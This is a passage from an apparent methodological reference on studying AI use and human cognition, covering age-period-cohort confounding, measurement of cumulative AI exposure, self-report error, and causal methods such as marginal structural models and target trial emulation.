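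The demographer Norman Ryder thought that researchers should give up on separating age, period and cohort effects, which he called "a question without an answer". *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) develops his alternative of describing how each birth cohort changes with age and how it differs from earlier cohorts at the same age. This is enough for an employer who wants to know whether 25-year-olds in 2035 write worse than 25-year-olds did in 2020, but a government considering restricting AI in schools also needs to know why.

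### What existing studies of cognition show

For most of the twentieth century, each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before, a pattern called the Flynn effect. Guo and Zheng (2023), in *New evidence of trends in cognitive function among middle-aged and older adults*, cite long-running research by Schaie and colleagues in which later birth cohorts also declined more slowly. More recently, some studies have found that the gains slowed or reversed, but *Cognitive performance trends among European older adults* reports that memory and verbal fluency among people aged 60 to 94 still improved between 2007 and 2017. Education explained about a fifth of that gain.

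The reversal began before chatbots existed. Falling scores after 2022 could simply be more of the same.

Beard, Hanewald and colleagues (2024), in *Cohort trends in intrinsic capacity in England and China*, analysed tests of 14,710 people aged 60 and over in England between 2002 and 2019. At a given age, cognitive scores were 0.042 units higher for each later year of birth. The researchers think better schooling and nutrition in childhood may explain much of this. But their model includes age and year of birth without a separate period effect, so 0.042 is the sum of the birth-cohort and period slopes.

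People born in 1940 turned 62 in 2002, and those born in 1950 turned 62 in 2012. Anything that raised scores between 2002 and 2012 would look like an advantage of being born later. Some of the people born in 1950 had also taken the tests several times by age 62, while those born in 1940 were taking them for the first time.

Middle-aged Americans showed the opposite pattern. *Trends in cognitive outcomes in middle-aged Americans across three birth cohorts* (Brown, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,852 people who joined a national study at ages 50 to 56. After adjustment for education, wealth and health, those born from 1954 to 1959 started 0.69 points lower on a 27-point test than those born from 1942 to 1947. Their scores then declined more slowly, by a difference of 0.12 points a year, which would close the gap in about six years.

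This fits the break that Reynolds found after 1947. But the earlier group joined in 1998 and the later one in 2010, so the gap again combines birth-cohort and period effects. In 2006 the study also began interviewing more people at home and fewer by telephone, which could have affected both the starting scores and the rate of decline.

The two studies of China used the same national survey, but their results seem to conflict. Beard and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.032 units with each later year of birth among people aged 60 and over. Guo and Zheng studied people aged 45 and over and found that scores fell across birth years 1943 to 1955, then recovered in later cohorts. Their study used the hierarchical model, which tends to flatten the birth-cohort slope.

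Their model attributed the improvement to calendar year instead. Before adjustment for education and other characteristics, its predicted scores rose from 12.69 in 2011 to 13.32 in 2018. This rise of 0.09 points a year, or about 0.03 standard deviations, is close to the figure from Beard and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different scales and ages. But their estimates of *b* + *p* may be largely the same, with the studies differing only in which of the two terms they attribute the improvement to.

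Guo and Zheng's most useful result is probably the bend in the cohort trend among people born in the late 1950s, which doesn't depend on how the model divides the slopes among age, period and cohort. They link the bend to the famine of 1959 to 1961 and to the disruption of schooling during the Cultural Revolution.

A very rapid change between birth cohorts can suggest that something other than birth year is involved. *Generational Differences in Age-Specific Dementia Prevalence Rates* reports that in Europe, 30.2% of people born from 1934 to 1938 had dementia at ages 81 to 85, compared with 15.2% of those born from 1939 to 1943. A difference in birth year is unlikely to halve the risk so quickly. The later group reached 81 in 2020 at the earliest, so they were all tested at those ages during or after the pandemic. Deaths among frail people, or changes in who took part, could explain some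 of the difference.

A few studies try to explain the trends as well as date them. *Demographic and biosocial determinants of beneficial trends in older adult cognition* (2026) compared older adults in the US and England in 2004 and 2018 and attributed most of their cognitive improvement to better-educated birth cohorts. Diabetes, divorce and psychological conditions reduced the improvement in some groups. Education is a plausible cause, but the method divides the differences between two populations among contributing factors and does not test what would have happened with less schooling.

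These background trends are large enough to hide an effect of AI. The gap in Brown and colleagues' study is more than a quarter of a standard deviation and built up over 12 years. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, the plain chatbot lowered exam scores by about a fifth. The trends also differ by country and generation, so analysts can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people over 45, but many of the worries about AI concern people under 25.

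### Years of AI use create the same problem

None of these methodological papers deals with AI. The argument below is this reference's own application of their algebra.

Suppose everyone had started using AI in 2023. For every person,

years since first use = calendar year − 2023.

Suppose everyone in a study started using AI assistants in 2023 and their scores then fell by 0.1 points a year. Nobody could tell from those years alone how much of the fall came from accumulated AI use and how much from other steady changes. Age at first use would equal 2023 minus the year of birth, so any harm from starting young could not be distinguished from a birth-cohort effect.

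In practice, people start using AI at different times and use it to different degrees. In 2032, researchers could compare 20-year-olds who started two years earlier with 20-year-olds who started six years earlier. Both groups would be the same age, born in the same year and tested in the same year, so a trend shared by everyone of that age could not explain a difference between them. Researchers could also compare light and heavy users who started at the same time.

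This is the strongest argument for recording individual AI use instead of relying on population averages, provided that researchers can measure that use accurately. The comparison also assumes that early and late starters are otherwise alike. Angrisani and colleagues found that more able people are more likely to use language models, which suggests that early and late starters often differ in other ways.

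Varied starting dates don't solve every problem, however. For everyone who has used AI,

age = age at first use + years since first use.

Suppose two groups of 20-year-olds are alike except that one started using AI at 10 and the other at 15, and the early starters score one point lower. Perhaps each extra year of use lowers scores by 0.2 points. Or perhaps the length of use doesn't matter, and each year of delay before starting raises them by 0.2 points. If the harm comes from length of use, a 20-year-old could limit it by stopping now. If it comes from starting young, stopping now may not help, but parents could protect younger children by making them wait.

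Comparing people who have used AI for the same number of years but started at different ages doesn't isolate the effect of starting age, because their current ages differ too. Someone who started at 10 and has used AI for five years is 15, while someone who started at 15 and has used it for five years is 20 and has had five more years of school. Recruiting people who started in other calendar years doesn't help, because their current age also equals their starting age plus their years of use. Comparing heavy and light users can show what an extra hour a day does, but not whether starting early matters more than using AI for longer.

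Even randomly assigning children to start using AI assistants at 10 or at 15 would not remove the problem, because by age 20 the early starters would still have five more years of use.

People who never use AI can show how scores change with age alone. For example, non-users might gain eight points between 15 and 20, while among people with five years of use, 20-year-olds score nine points higher than 15-year-olds. The extra point would be the benefit of starting five years later, or 0.2 points per year of delay. A gap of eight points would suggest no benefit from waiting. This comparison works only if, without AI, users would have developed like non-users, and non-users are becoming scarcer and more unusual.

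People who stop using AI can also help, because their years of use no longer equal their age minus their age at first use. But they add another unknown, the number of years since they stopped, because any loss may partly fade in that time. A trial could start people on AI at the same age, then vary how long they use it and how long they wait between stopping and being tested. It would need many groups, and some people would have to give up AI for years.

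Comparing people within the same year also misses any harm from ambient exposure to AI, because that harm changes with the calendar year for everyone and is therefore part of the period effect.

### What a break after 2022 could show

A bend in the period effect after 2022 would be useful evidence about AI's effect on everyone, including people who don't use it, and analysts could detect it without solving the identification problem. But things other than AI could also have changed around that time.

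Suppose pupils' scores fell during school closures, then recovered by 0.5 points a year until 2022 and by only 0.2 points a year afterwards. AI may account for the 0.3-point difference, but recoveries also often slow down by themselves, because the pupils who can catch up easily do so first. If that happened here, an analyst who assumed that the recovery would have continued at 0.5 points a year would wrongly attribute the slowdown to AI. The same assumption could also hide harm from AI. If the recovery would otherwise have sped up, perhaps because of extra tutoring, AI could be holding scores back even while they kept rising by 0.5 points a year.

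The gradual spread of AI makes its effect on cognition harder to separate from the effects of age, period and birth cohort. Many people started using chatbots long after ChatGPT's release, so an AI effect would appear in average cognitive scores as a gentle curve instead of a sharp break. Many other gradual changes could produce a similar curve.

Comparing tasks can rule out some of these rival explanations, as in the ALEKS study, which compared problems that students can easily paste into a chatbot with problems they can't. Comparing age groups can also help. School closures affected people who were pupils in 2020 and 2021, so any lasting damage should stay with those people as they get older. If AI harms people's writing at work, the decline should appear in the same years among 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds, and should be larger in occupations that use AI more.

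Some of the best evidence on children will come in 2032, when those born in 2017 turn 15. Most of them started school after the long closures had ended. If 15-year-olds' unassisted scores are still falling then, lost schooling in 2020 can't be the direct cause. AI would be a more likely cause, along with phones, changes in teaching and whatever was already slowing the Flynn effect.

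## Whether AI use can be measured over years

Comparing 20-year-olds who started using AI at different ages is useful only if researchers know how each of them has used it since. Researchers disagree about what to record. The simplest option is to count hours, days of use or messages. The trial in a university proofs course, for example, related exam scores to the number of chatbot messages. Ru argues that such counts can hide large differences in what people delegate.

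Ru distinguishes carrying out a step from setting the goal, judging the answer and deciding when to stop. A student can let an assistant do most of the work on an essay and still make all of those decisions, or type every word herself while following the assistant's plan. Her habits can also change while her message count stays the same, for example if a serious error makes her start checking every answer. Ru presents this as a proposition and suggests testing whether knowing what people delegate improves predictions of how they do later, after accounting for their ability and how much they use the assistant. If it doesn't, measuring the amount of use is enough.

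Simple counts of AI use contain some information. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI used chatbots more often than the others, but session length did not differ significantly. Feeling dependent is not the same as losing a skill, but a survey with room for only one question should probably ask how often people use AI rather than how long each session lasts.

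### The dimensions of use

Parikh and colleagues propose describing an individual's exposure along five dimensions:

- access: whether a person has the device, connection and technical ability to use AI;
- tools: which systems she uses, and through which channels;
- intensity: how often and for how long she uses them, and whether her use is rising or falling;
- purpose: for example education, work, health, emotional support or entertainment;
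- dependency: how much she relies on AI, and how acceptable that is to the people around her.

A study of cognition would have to adapt two of these. Purpose is too broad, because "education" covers both a student who asks for a finished essay and one who asks for criticism of her own. Dependency overlaps with the outcome, because a student who can no longer write without help will say that she relies on AI. An exposure measure that included dependency would therefore partly measure the loss of skill it is meant to help explain. Researchers should record dependency but keep it out of the exposure total.

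*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes a self-check that shows what questions about delegation could look like. People report how often they did specific things in the last two weeks, and they get separate scores for reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. Alam has no evidence yet that the answers are reliable or valid, so a cohort study would have to test such questions first.

### Adding up the years

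The simplest measure of cumulative exposure is the sum of the hours *h* that a person used AI in each year up to year *T*:

*E* = *h*(1) + *h*(2) + … + *h*(*T*).

Epidemiologists similarly measure smoking in pack-years. One pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so a pack a day for 20 years and two packs a day for ten both come to 20 pack-years. This works fairly well because cigarettes are much alike and smokers know roughly how many packs they buy, whereas what people do in an hour of AI use varies.

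The next step is to weight each hour by type of use. Suppose researchers count an hour in which the assistant writes drafts, *D*, in full, and an hour in which it comments on the student's own drafts, *C*, as a quarter. The weighted use in year *t* is

*A*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) + 0.25 × *C*(*t*).

Older use may matter less, because people can recover a skill. If a share *r* of any effect survives each year, as in the formula in the first section, the measure should discount earlier use at the same rate:

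*E* = *A*(*T*) + *r* × *A*(*T* − 1) + *r*² × *A*(*T* − 2) + …

With *r* = 1 every year counts equally, and with *r* = 0 only the last one counts.

Two invented students, Ana and Ben, each use an assistant for 200 hours a year from 2027 to 2030. Ana lets it write her essays for two years, then writes them herself and asks only for comments. Ben does the same in reverse order. The last row of the table uses *r* = 0.5.

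| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 | AI writes drafts | AI comments on drafts |
| 2029 and 2030 | AI comments on drafts | AI writes drafts |
| Total hours | 800 | 800 |
| Weighted by type | 500 | 500 |
| Weighted by type and recency | 150 | 319 |

Only the last measure distinguishes Ana from Ben, and it may rank them in the wrong order. If the danger is that an existing skill decays, Ben is probably worse off, because he has written little for two years. But if both students should have learned to write in 2027 and 2028, Ana may have missed something that she never caught up on. A study of skills that students never acquired would have to give the early years more weight than the later ones.

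Researchers should store the hours of AI use for each year and type of use, so that analysts can calculate different totals for different outcomes. They should choose the weights for these totals before seeing any test scores, since anyone who tries enough weights will eventually find an effect. Alternatively, they can enter the hours spent getting comments and the hours spent getting drafts as separate variables and estimate an effect for each. The analysis could then show that comments help while drafts harm, though it would need a larger sample.

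Weights could come from a measure that Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, developed for work on a computer. If a task would take *m* steps without AI and takes *n* steps with it, the score is

(*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

A person who needs six steps instead of ten scores 0.4. Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Time pressure usually makes people rely more on tools, and the average score was higher with one hour (0.45) than with four (0.31). Two conventional measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental load, did not differ significantly between the two time limits. But the share of code rose from 5% to 15%, so a larger study might have found a significant difference in that measure too.

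The score requires recordings of keystrokes and screenshots, which participants are unlikely to keep providing for ten years. Researchers could instead score a sample of each type of task and use the average scores as weights. These weights would reflect how much work people hand over to the AI, which is not necessarily harmful. Some developers with fairly high scores understood their code well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

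### Agents and changing models

Time spent using AI is a much worse measure of delegation when agents can work alone for hours. Suppose one student spends two minutes asking an agent to research and write a report, which takes the agent three hours. Another student spends two hours discussing her own draft with a chatbot. An app log would show the second student as the far heavier user, in both minutes and messages, although the first delegated nearly all of the work.

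The agent's running time wouldn't reliably measure how much work the student delegates or how much practice she loses. A faster model could finish the same report in half the time next year, and she would have delegated just as much. The agent might also spend three hours on something she would never have done herself, such as comparing 500 sources, in which case she loses no practice.

Researchers need to know the size of the task as well as the offloading score, because the work a user would otherwise have done is what matters. If a report would have taken her 40 steps and she does two, she skips 38. If she cuts a four-step email to two steps, she skips only two, even though her score is still 0.5.

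It may be easier to measure how much mental work people still do themselves than to measure their AI use. Ru recommends adding up how often people perform particular mental operations, how much of this they do independently, and how much effort and feedback it involves. Asking a student how many pages she wrote last week before turning to AI for help will mean much the same in 2035 as it does now, even if the tools change. Studies would still need a record of AI use, because she may write less for other reasons, such as having a teacher who sets fewer essays.

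Chatbots change between waves as well. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from the model rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. People may also have become more willing to follow suggestions, but whatever the cause, an hour with ChatGPT in 2025 was a different exposure from an hour in 2023.

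Randomised evidence suggests that the model itself can change how people use it, though the measured difference is small. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a three-week trial with 1,015 participants. People whose chatbot flattered or contradicted them asked it for judgments, decisions or personal messages in about 5.5% of their prompts, compared with 4.4% for people with a more balanced chatbot.

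Researchers can partly deal with changing models by recording which model each person used and when. They could also send the same set of typical student requests to every new version and note how often it gives a finished answer instead of a hint. The results would only approximate what each student gets, because assistants adapt to their users.

### Ways to record use

Researchers have five main sources of data on personal use. None of them covers ambient exposure well.

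| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Consent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Poor for amounts, and probably for types of use | Everyone, including non-users, and every tool they notice | Simple | Low |
| App logs | Good for minutes, but little on what people delegate | Only devices that carry the logging software | People must accept tracking | Moderate |
| Provider data | Very good for one company's service | That company's users | Linking records to test scores needs each user's agreement | Low per person, if the company cooperates |
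| Donated chat histories | Full record of requests and answers | People willing to share, usually for one service | Difficult, because chats are private and may mention others | Moderate to high |
| Experience sampling (short questions during daily life) | Good for recent use | People who tolerate frequent interruptions | Simple, but demanding | High |

AI companies have the largest records of AI use. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used AI to summarise patterns in one million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, without anyone reading the raw text. Such summaries can describe a company's users as a group, but a cohort study has to match each person's use to their own test scores.

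Donated histories allow that match and reach back to before a study began, but they are hard to get. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' screening survey, 139 met the entry criteria and only 52 completed the study. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a donated history and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These minimums exclude the light users a cohort study needs for comparison.

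A donated history may also be incomplete. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of 408 people who had donated ChatGPT histories also used another chatbot more than once a month. If a student switched to another company's chatbot, she would look in her donated history as if she had nearly stopped using AI.

Evidence on whether donors are typical is mixed. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, people who agreed to share a second kind of record reported using ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't, but both groups had already donated once. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 users of the companion service Character.AI who shared their chats were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer, and had told it more about themselves than those who refused.

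Privacy protections can limit what researchers do later. In Cheng and colleagues' study, software labelled each message, and participants shared only the labels and totals. This probably makes people more willing to take part, but nobody can relabel the old messages when a better classification appears. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revise their choices during a study. A child who joins at ten with a parent's permission should get to decide again as an adult.

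With experience sampling, participants don't have to remember their AI use for long. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a browser extension detected AI conversations and showed people questions about them straight away. The trial lasted two weeks and had eight participants, all of whom used Chrome and Gmail. A large cohort could use the same method for one week a year.

Researchers have to collect usage data often, whatever its source. Among Cheng and colleagues' donors, the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year. If that continued for three years, a participant's answer from the first wave would be only about an eighth of their use by the end.

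### How closely reports match records

The best evidence on the accuracy of self-reports comes from older technology. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies, mostly of phones and social media, with about 52,000 participants. Reported and logged use correlated at 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). The average report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons, and the rest were evenly split between over- and under-reporting. Questionnaires on problematic use correlated with logged use at only 0.25, which is another reason not to measure exposure with a dependence scale.

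Better wording makes self-reports only somewhat more accurate. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues) compared answers to ten survey questions with Facebook's server logs for 49,934 people in 15 countries. Answers to even the best question correlated at only 0.42 with actual use, and people overestimated the time they spent on the site.

People may be better at reporting whether they used AI at all for a task they have just finished. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, permission to use AI raised use by 65.9 percentage points when measured from students' ChatGPT accounts and by 60.9 points when measured from their own reports. The similar averages suggest that a simple question about a recent event works reasonably well, though they don't prove that each student answered correctly.

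Recalling types of use is much harder. Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 donors to rank eight ways of using AI for personal questions, such as asking it to make a decision or asking it for options. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Donors particularly underestimated how often they asked AI to decide, judge or write for them. When one of these was among their three most frequent uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses that left more of the thinking to them.

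The labels are also imperfect. Cheng and colleagues classified the messages with a language model, whose labels matched those of each of two human experts on 72 to 74% of a test sample. Participants may also have understood the categories differently, although nearly all of them accepted the results as accurate. The study covered personal questions, not schoolwork, and included only people who had used AI heavily enough to qualify. Its findings still matter for studies of delegation, because people under-reported the uses most likely to replace their own thinking.

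AI use is hard to measure partly because people don't notice how readily they turn to it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but they used it for 47%. People also conceal their use. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users surveyed said they had hidden it from someone. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) warns that students may under-report uses they consider improper, though its survey results broadly agreed with published analyses of chat logs.

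Having people check their records before they answer is a simple step that could improve self-reports. The survey in *Safety Nudges* (2026) asked participants to look over the past month's chats and then estimate how many messages they sent per day. Researchers could easily test whether this improves accuracy by asking a random half of participants to do it.

### What random error does to the results

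Suppose reported AI use correlates at 0.4 with true use, which is close to the figure for phones and social media. Suppose also that the reporting errors are random, meaning they are unrelated to true use, ability and everything else in the study.

The square of the correlation, 0.4² = 0.16, is the share of the variance in reports that reflects real differences in use. If true use has a standard deviation of two hours a week, its variance is 4, so the variance of the reports is 4 ÷ 0.16 = 25 and their standard deviation is five hours. People who report ten hours a week more than the mean therefore use AI only 1.6 hours more, on average.

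Suppose people who report ten more hours of AI use than others actually average only 1.6 more hours. If each actual hour lowers a test score by 0.5 points, their scores will average 0.8 points lower. The study will therefore estimate a loss of 0.08 points per reported hour, which is 16% of the true effect.

The correlation between AI use and test scores shrinks less, because it is multiplied by 0.4 instead of 0.16. A true correlation of 0.10 appears as 0.04. To detect a correlation *ρ* with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs approximately

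*n* = (2.8 ÷ *ρ*)²

people. That is about 780 for 0.10 and 4,900 for 0.04. Poor measurement thus makes the necessary sample more than six times as large, before anybody drops out.

Researchers can correct the slope by collecting accurate logs from a random subgroup of participants to learn how reported use relates to true use. They would estimate the factor of 0.16 in that subgroup and divide −0.08 by it to recover −0.5. With 500 people in the subgroup, the factor would be uncertain by about ±0.03, so the corrected slope could range from about −0.42 to −0.63, even ignoring other sources of error. The correction doesn't restore the lost power, because it scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate.

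Asking the same people repeatedly can help more. If each person's true use stayed constant for ten years and their reporting errors were independent each year, the average of ten annual reports would correlate at about 0.8 with true use. But someone who forgets to count the AI in her email program will probably forget it every year. If people's errors never changed, the later reports would add no information to the first.

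Some errors in reported use can make an effect look larger than it is. If everyone reports half their true hours, the estimated effect per reported hour is twice the true effect per hour.

### When error depends on ability

Errors in reported use are more dangerous when they are related to ability, because they can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose AI has no effect on writing, and strong and weak writers all use it for ten hours a week. If weak writers are embarrassed about their AI-written essays and report only six hours, while strong writers report ten, then people who report more use will also write better, and AI will look beneficial. If strong writers underreport instead, perhaps to protect their reputations, AI will look harmful. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

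Memory is a particularly difficult outcome to study because people rely on it to report their past AI use. If people with poor memories make larger random errors, the estimated effect of AI will shrink more for them than for others. Researchers might then conclude that AI affects only people with good memories. If heavy AI use did weaken memory, heavy users' reports would also become less reliable as the study went on.

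The subgroup with accurate logs has to include people of all abilities, so that researchers can estimate the errors separately for weak and strong writers. They should also repeat the check every few years, because tools and attitudes to AI change. Even then, students who want to hide their AI use are probably less likely to share their logs.

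## Whether confounding and selection can be removed

Even with a perfect record of everyone's AI use, researchers couldn't measure its effect on cognition just by comparing the test scores of heavy and light users. The main confounders are earlier ability, education, income, occupation, motivation, health and other screen use, and surveys show that several of them are correlated with AI use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of US adults with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that among Korean workers, graduates use generative AI more than people who left education after high school, and office workers and professionals use it more than manual workers. Richer and better-educated people also tend to score higher on cognitive tests, so a simple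 comparison of adults would probably make AI's effect on cognition look better than it is.

School records wouldn't fully correct for this. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) linked a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to government registers. Within the same occupation, people who used ChatGPT at work had earned slightly more before it existed, after adjustment for age and experience. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign of greater ability, but users' school grades were no better than other people's, so a study that adjusted only for grades would miss whatever the earnings reflect.

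Students' motives may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Contractor and Reyes argue that students who value learning less, or who see college mainly as a signal to employers, have more reason to let AI do their work. *Predicting ChatGPT Use in Assignments* (2025) finds that students rely on ChatGPT more in subjects where their interest or ability is lower, and Dolan (2025), in *Too much ChatGPT?*, describes a study in which more conscientious students used AI less. So AI may look too good in a study that compares adult users with non-users, and too harmful in one that compares students by how much they delegate.

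The kind of person who uses AI can also change quickly. McGehee (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Student Usage in Online Learning*, analysed about 26,000 enrolments in online school courses in Michigan. In 2024, students who used AI both to do tasks and to explain things got grades 2.2 points lower than non-users. A year later the gap was 0.2 points. McGehee suggests that students were learning to use AI better, but only about a quarter of them were returning, so the gap may have narrowed because better students had started using AI. Grades from before each course could help separate the two explanations.

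### A false effect, and how weighting removes it

Suppose AI has no effect on writing. In a group of 1,000 people, half are strong writers who average 110 on a test, and 30% of them use AI. The other half average 90, and 60% of them use it.

| | Strong writers | Weak writers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 | 300 | 96.7 |
| Non-users | 350 | 200 | 102.7 |
| Users, weighted | 500 | 500 | 100 |
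| Non-users, weighted | 500 | 500 | 100 |

Users score six points lower only because a larger share of them were weak writers to begin with. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each person as 1 ÷ *p* people, where *p* is the probability that someone with her characteristics would make the choice she made. A strong writer has a 0.3 probability of using AI, so each one who uses it counts as 3.33 people, while a weak writer who uses it counts as 1.67. A strong writer who doesn't use AI counts as 1.43 people, and a weak writer who doesn't counts as 2.5. After weighting, each group is half strong writers and half weak writers, and both groups average 100.

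Weighting assumes exchangeability. Here that means that if no one had used AI, strong writers who use it would have scored the same on average as strong writers who don't, and likewise for weak writers. As *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* points out, any unmeasured variable related to both the exposure and the outcome puts this assumption in doubt.

A confounder can still bias the results if researchers measure it badly. If their ability test puts one writer in five in the wrong half, weighting by the test result gives users an average of 97.8 and non-users 101.8. Two-thirds of the false gap remains, and a larger sample wouldn't shrink it. A cohort study therefore needs an accurate baseline test, and preferably more than one.

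### When grades and AI use affect each other

Over several years, cause and effect can run in both directions. A student whose grades fall may turn to AI, the AI may affect her next grades, and those grades may affect whether she keeps using it.

In an invented two-term study, a lottery gives AI to 400 of 800 students in the first term. Of these 400, 60% get poor midyear grades, compared with 40% of the others. In the second term students choose whether to use AI, and 75% of those with poor midyear grades use it, compared with 25% of those with good grades. Students with good midyear grades average 100 on the final exam and those with poor grades average 90, whether or not they use AI in the second term.

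First-term use lowers final scores by two points on average, because it gives an extra 20% of students poor grades, and poor grades lower final scores by ten points. Second-term use has no effect.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of first-term use | Estimated effect of second-term use |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | −2 | 0 |
| Ignore midyear grades | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Compare students with the same midyear grades | 0 | 0 |
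| Weight by midyear grades | −2 | 0 |

Midyear grades confound the effect of second-term AI use, so ignoring them makes AI use in that term look harmful. But first-term use does its harm by lowering those same grades, so comparing students with equal midyear grades hides that harm. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* describes this as blocking the effect that runs through the confounder.

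Adjusting for midyear grades in the ordinary way can also make AI look helpful when it isn't. Suppose an unrecorded illness lowers both midyear grades and final exam scores. Among students with poor midyear grades, those who used AI may have done badly because of the AI, while those who didn't are more likely to have been ill. The non-users then do worse on average in the final exam because more of them are ill, and early AI use appears protective.

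Marginal structural models avoid both problems by using midyear grades to calculate weights and then leaving them out of the final comparison. They are "structural" because they describe the scores people would have had under each history of AI use, and "marginal" because they average those scores over the whole population. For two terms, the model is

average *Y*(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *α* + *β*₁*a*₁ + *β*₂*a*₂,

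where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are 1 for a term with AI and 0 for a term without it. *Investigating the causal effect of socioeconomic status on quality of care* gives the usual "stabilised" weight for a person at time *t*:

SW(*t*) = ∏ P[*A*(*k*) | earlier *A*, *L*(0)] ÷ P[*A*(*k*) | earlier *A*, *L*(0), …, *L*(*k*)].

- ∏ means multiplying the ratios for every period *k* from 0 to *t*.
- *A*(*k*) is the person's actual AI use in period *k*.
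- *L*(0) is what researchers knew about her at the start, such as her parents' education.
- *L*(*k*) is what they knew by period *k*, including her latest grades.

The denominator of each ratio is the probability of her choice given everything on record. The numerator is the same probability calculated without whatever has changed since the start, which keeps most weights close to 1 and makes the estimate more precise. Researchers who include *L*(0) in the numerator must also adjust for it in the final model.

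In the example, 55% of first-term users also use AI in the second term. The share is 25% among those with good midyear grades and 75% among those with poor ones. A student who uses AI in both terms therefore gets a weight of 0.55 ÷ 0.25 = 2.2 if their midyear grades are good and 0.55 ÷ 0.75 = 0.73 if they are poor. After all students are weighted this way, midyear grades no longer predict second-term use, and the model recovers the true effects.

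A cohort study would have to record grades, health, motivation and other screen use often enough to show whether they changed before or after AI use did. If a student's marks drop in October and she starts using AI in November, a survey every June can't show which happened first.

### Imitating a trial that nobody can run

Parikh and colleagues recommend marginal structural models and target trial emulation for studying AI. Target trial emulation means analysing observational data to imitate a specified randomised trial. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe two steps in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. Researchers first write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, then match each part to the data they have. The table does this for the effect of AI drafting on writing.

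| | Ideal trial | Cohort study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 12-year-olds with a writing score who have not used AI for schoolwork in the past year | The same |
| Strategies | For four years, let AI write most first drafts, or write every first draft yourself and ask AI only for comments | The same, judged from each term's records |
| Assignment | By lottery | Students choose, and researchers weight for recorded confounders |
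| Start of follow-up | Day of the lottery | First day of the term in which a student becomes eligible |
| Outcome | Writing without AI at 16 | The same |
| Effect | Average score if everyone followed one strategy, minus the average if everyone followed the other | The same |

This method can cover periods of four years or more. *Physical activity across mid-life and mortality outcomes in Australian women* used cohort data to imitate a trial in which women would have met exercise recommendations for 15 years.

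The eligibility rule excludes students who already use AI, because those who got into difficulty may have stopped, and the remaining users can make AI look safer than it is. Hansford and colleagues give a famous example from medicine. An observational study that included women already taking hormone therapy suggested that it protected against heart disease, but a later trial found that it raised the risk. Other researchers then reanalyzed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who weren't, and also found a higher risk.

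Follow-up has to start when a student becomes eligible, before anyone knows what she will do. Suppose researchers defined a "sustained user" as someone who had let AI write her drafts for four years. Every sustained user would, by definition, have stayed in the study for four years, while a student who used AI for two years, failed her exams and left school would not count as one. Epidemiologists call this guaranteed period immortal time. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of a cancer drug in which an analysis with this flaw made the drug appear to cut the risk by 44%, while a corrected analysis found no clear effect.

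On the first day, a student's record fits both strategies, so researchers can make two copies of it and assign one to each. They stop following a copy as soon as the student breaks the rules of its assigned strategy, and give more weight to similar students who still follow that strategy. A student who joins the study in one term and is still eligible in the next can also enter a second imitation trial that starts then.

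Emulations agree with real trials moderately well. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 106 emulated results with those of the trials they imitated and found a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.83 for the 62 pairs with the most similar designs. But 99 of the 106 concerned drugs, and the review excluded educational and behavioural interventions because they are hard to standardise and measure. Agreement also tended to be worse when a treatment took time to work. An effect of AI on writing would be behavioural and slow to appear, so emulations of it will probably be less accurate.

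*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* notes that treatment is assigned at random in a trial but not in its emulation. Even a perfect protocol leaves this one difference. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, therefore thinks the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do. The method is still worth using because it prevents mistakes that researchers would otherwise make on top of the confounding.

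### Comparing people with themselves or their siblings

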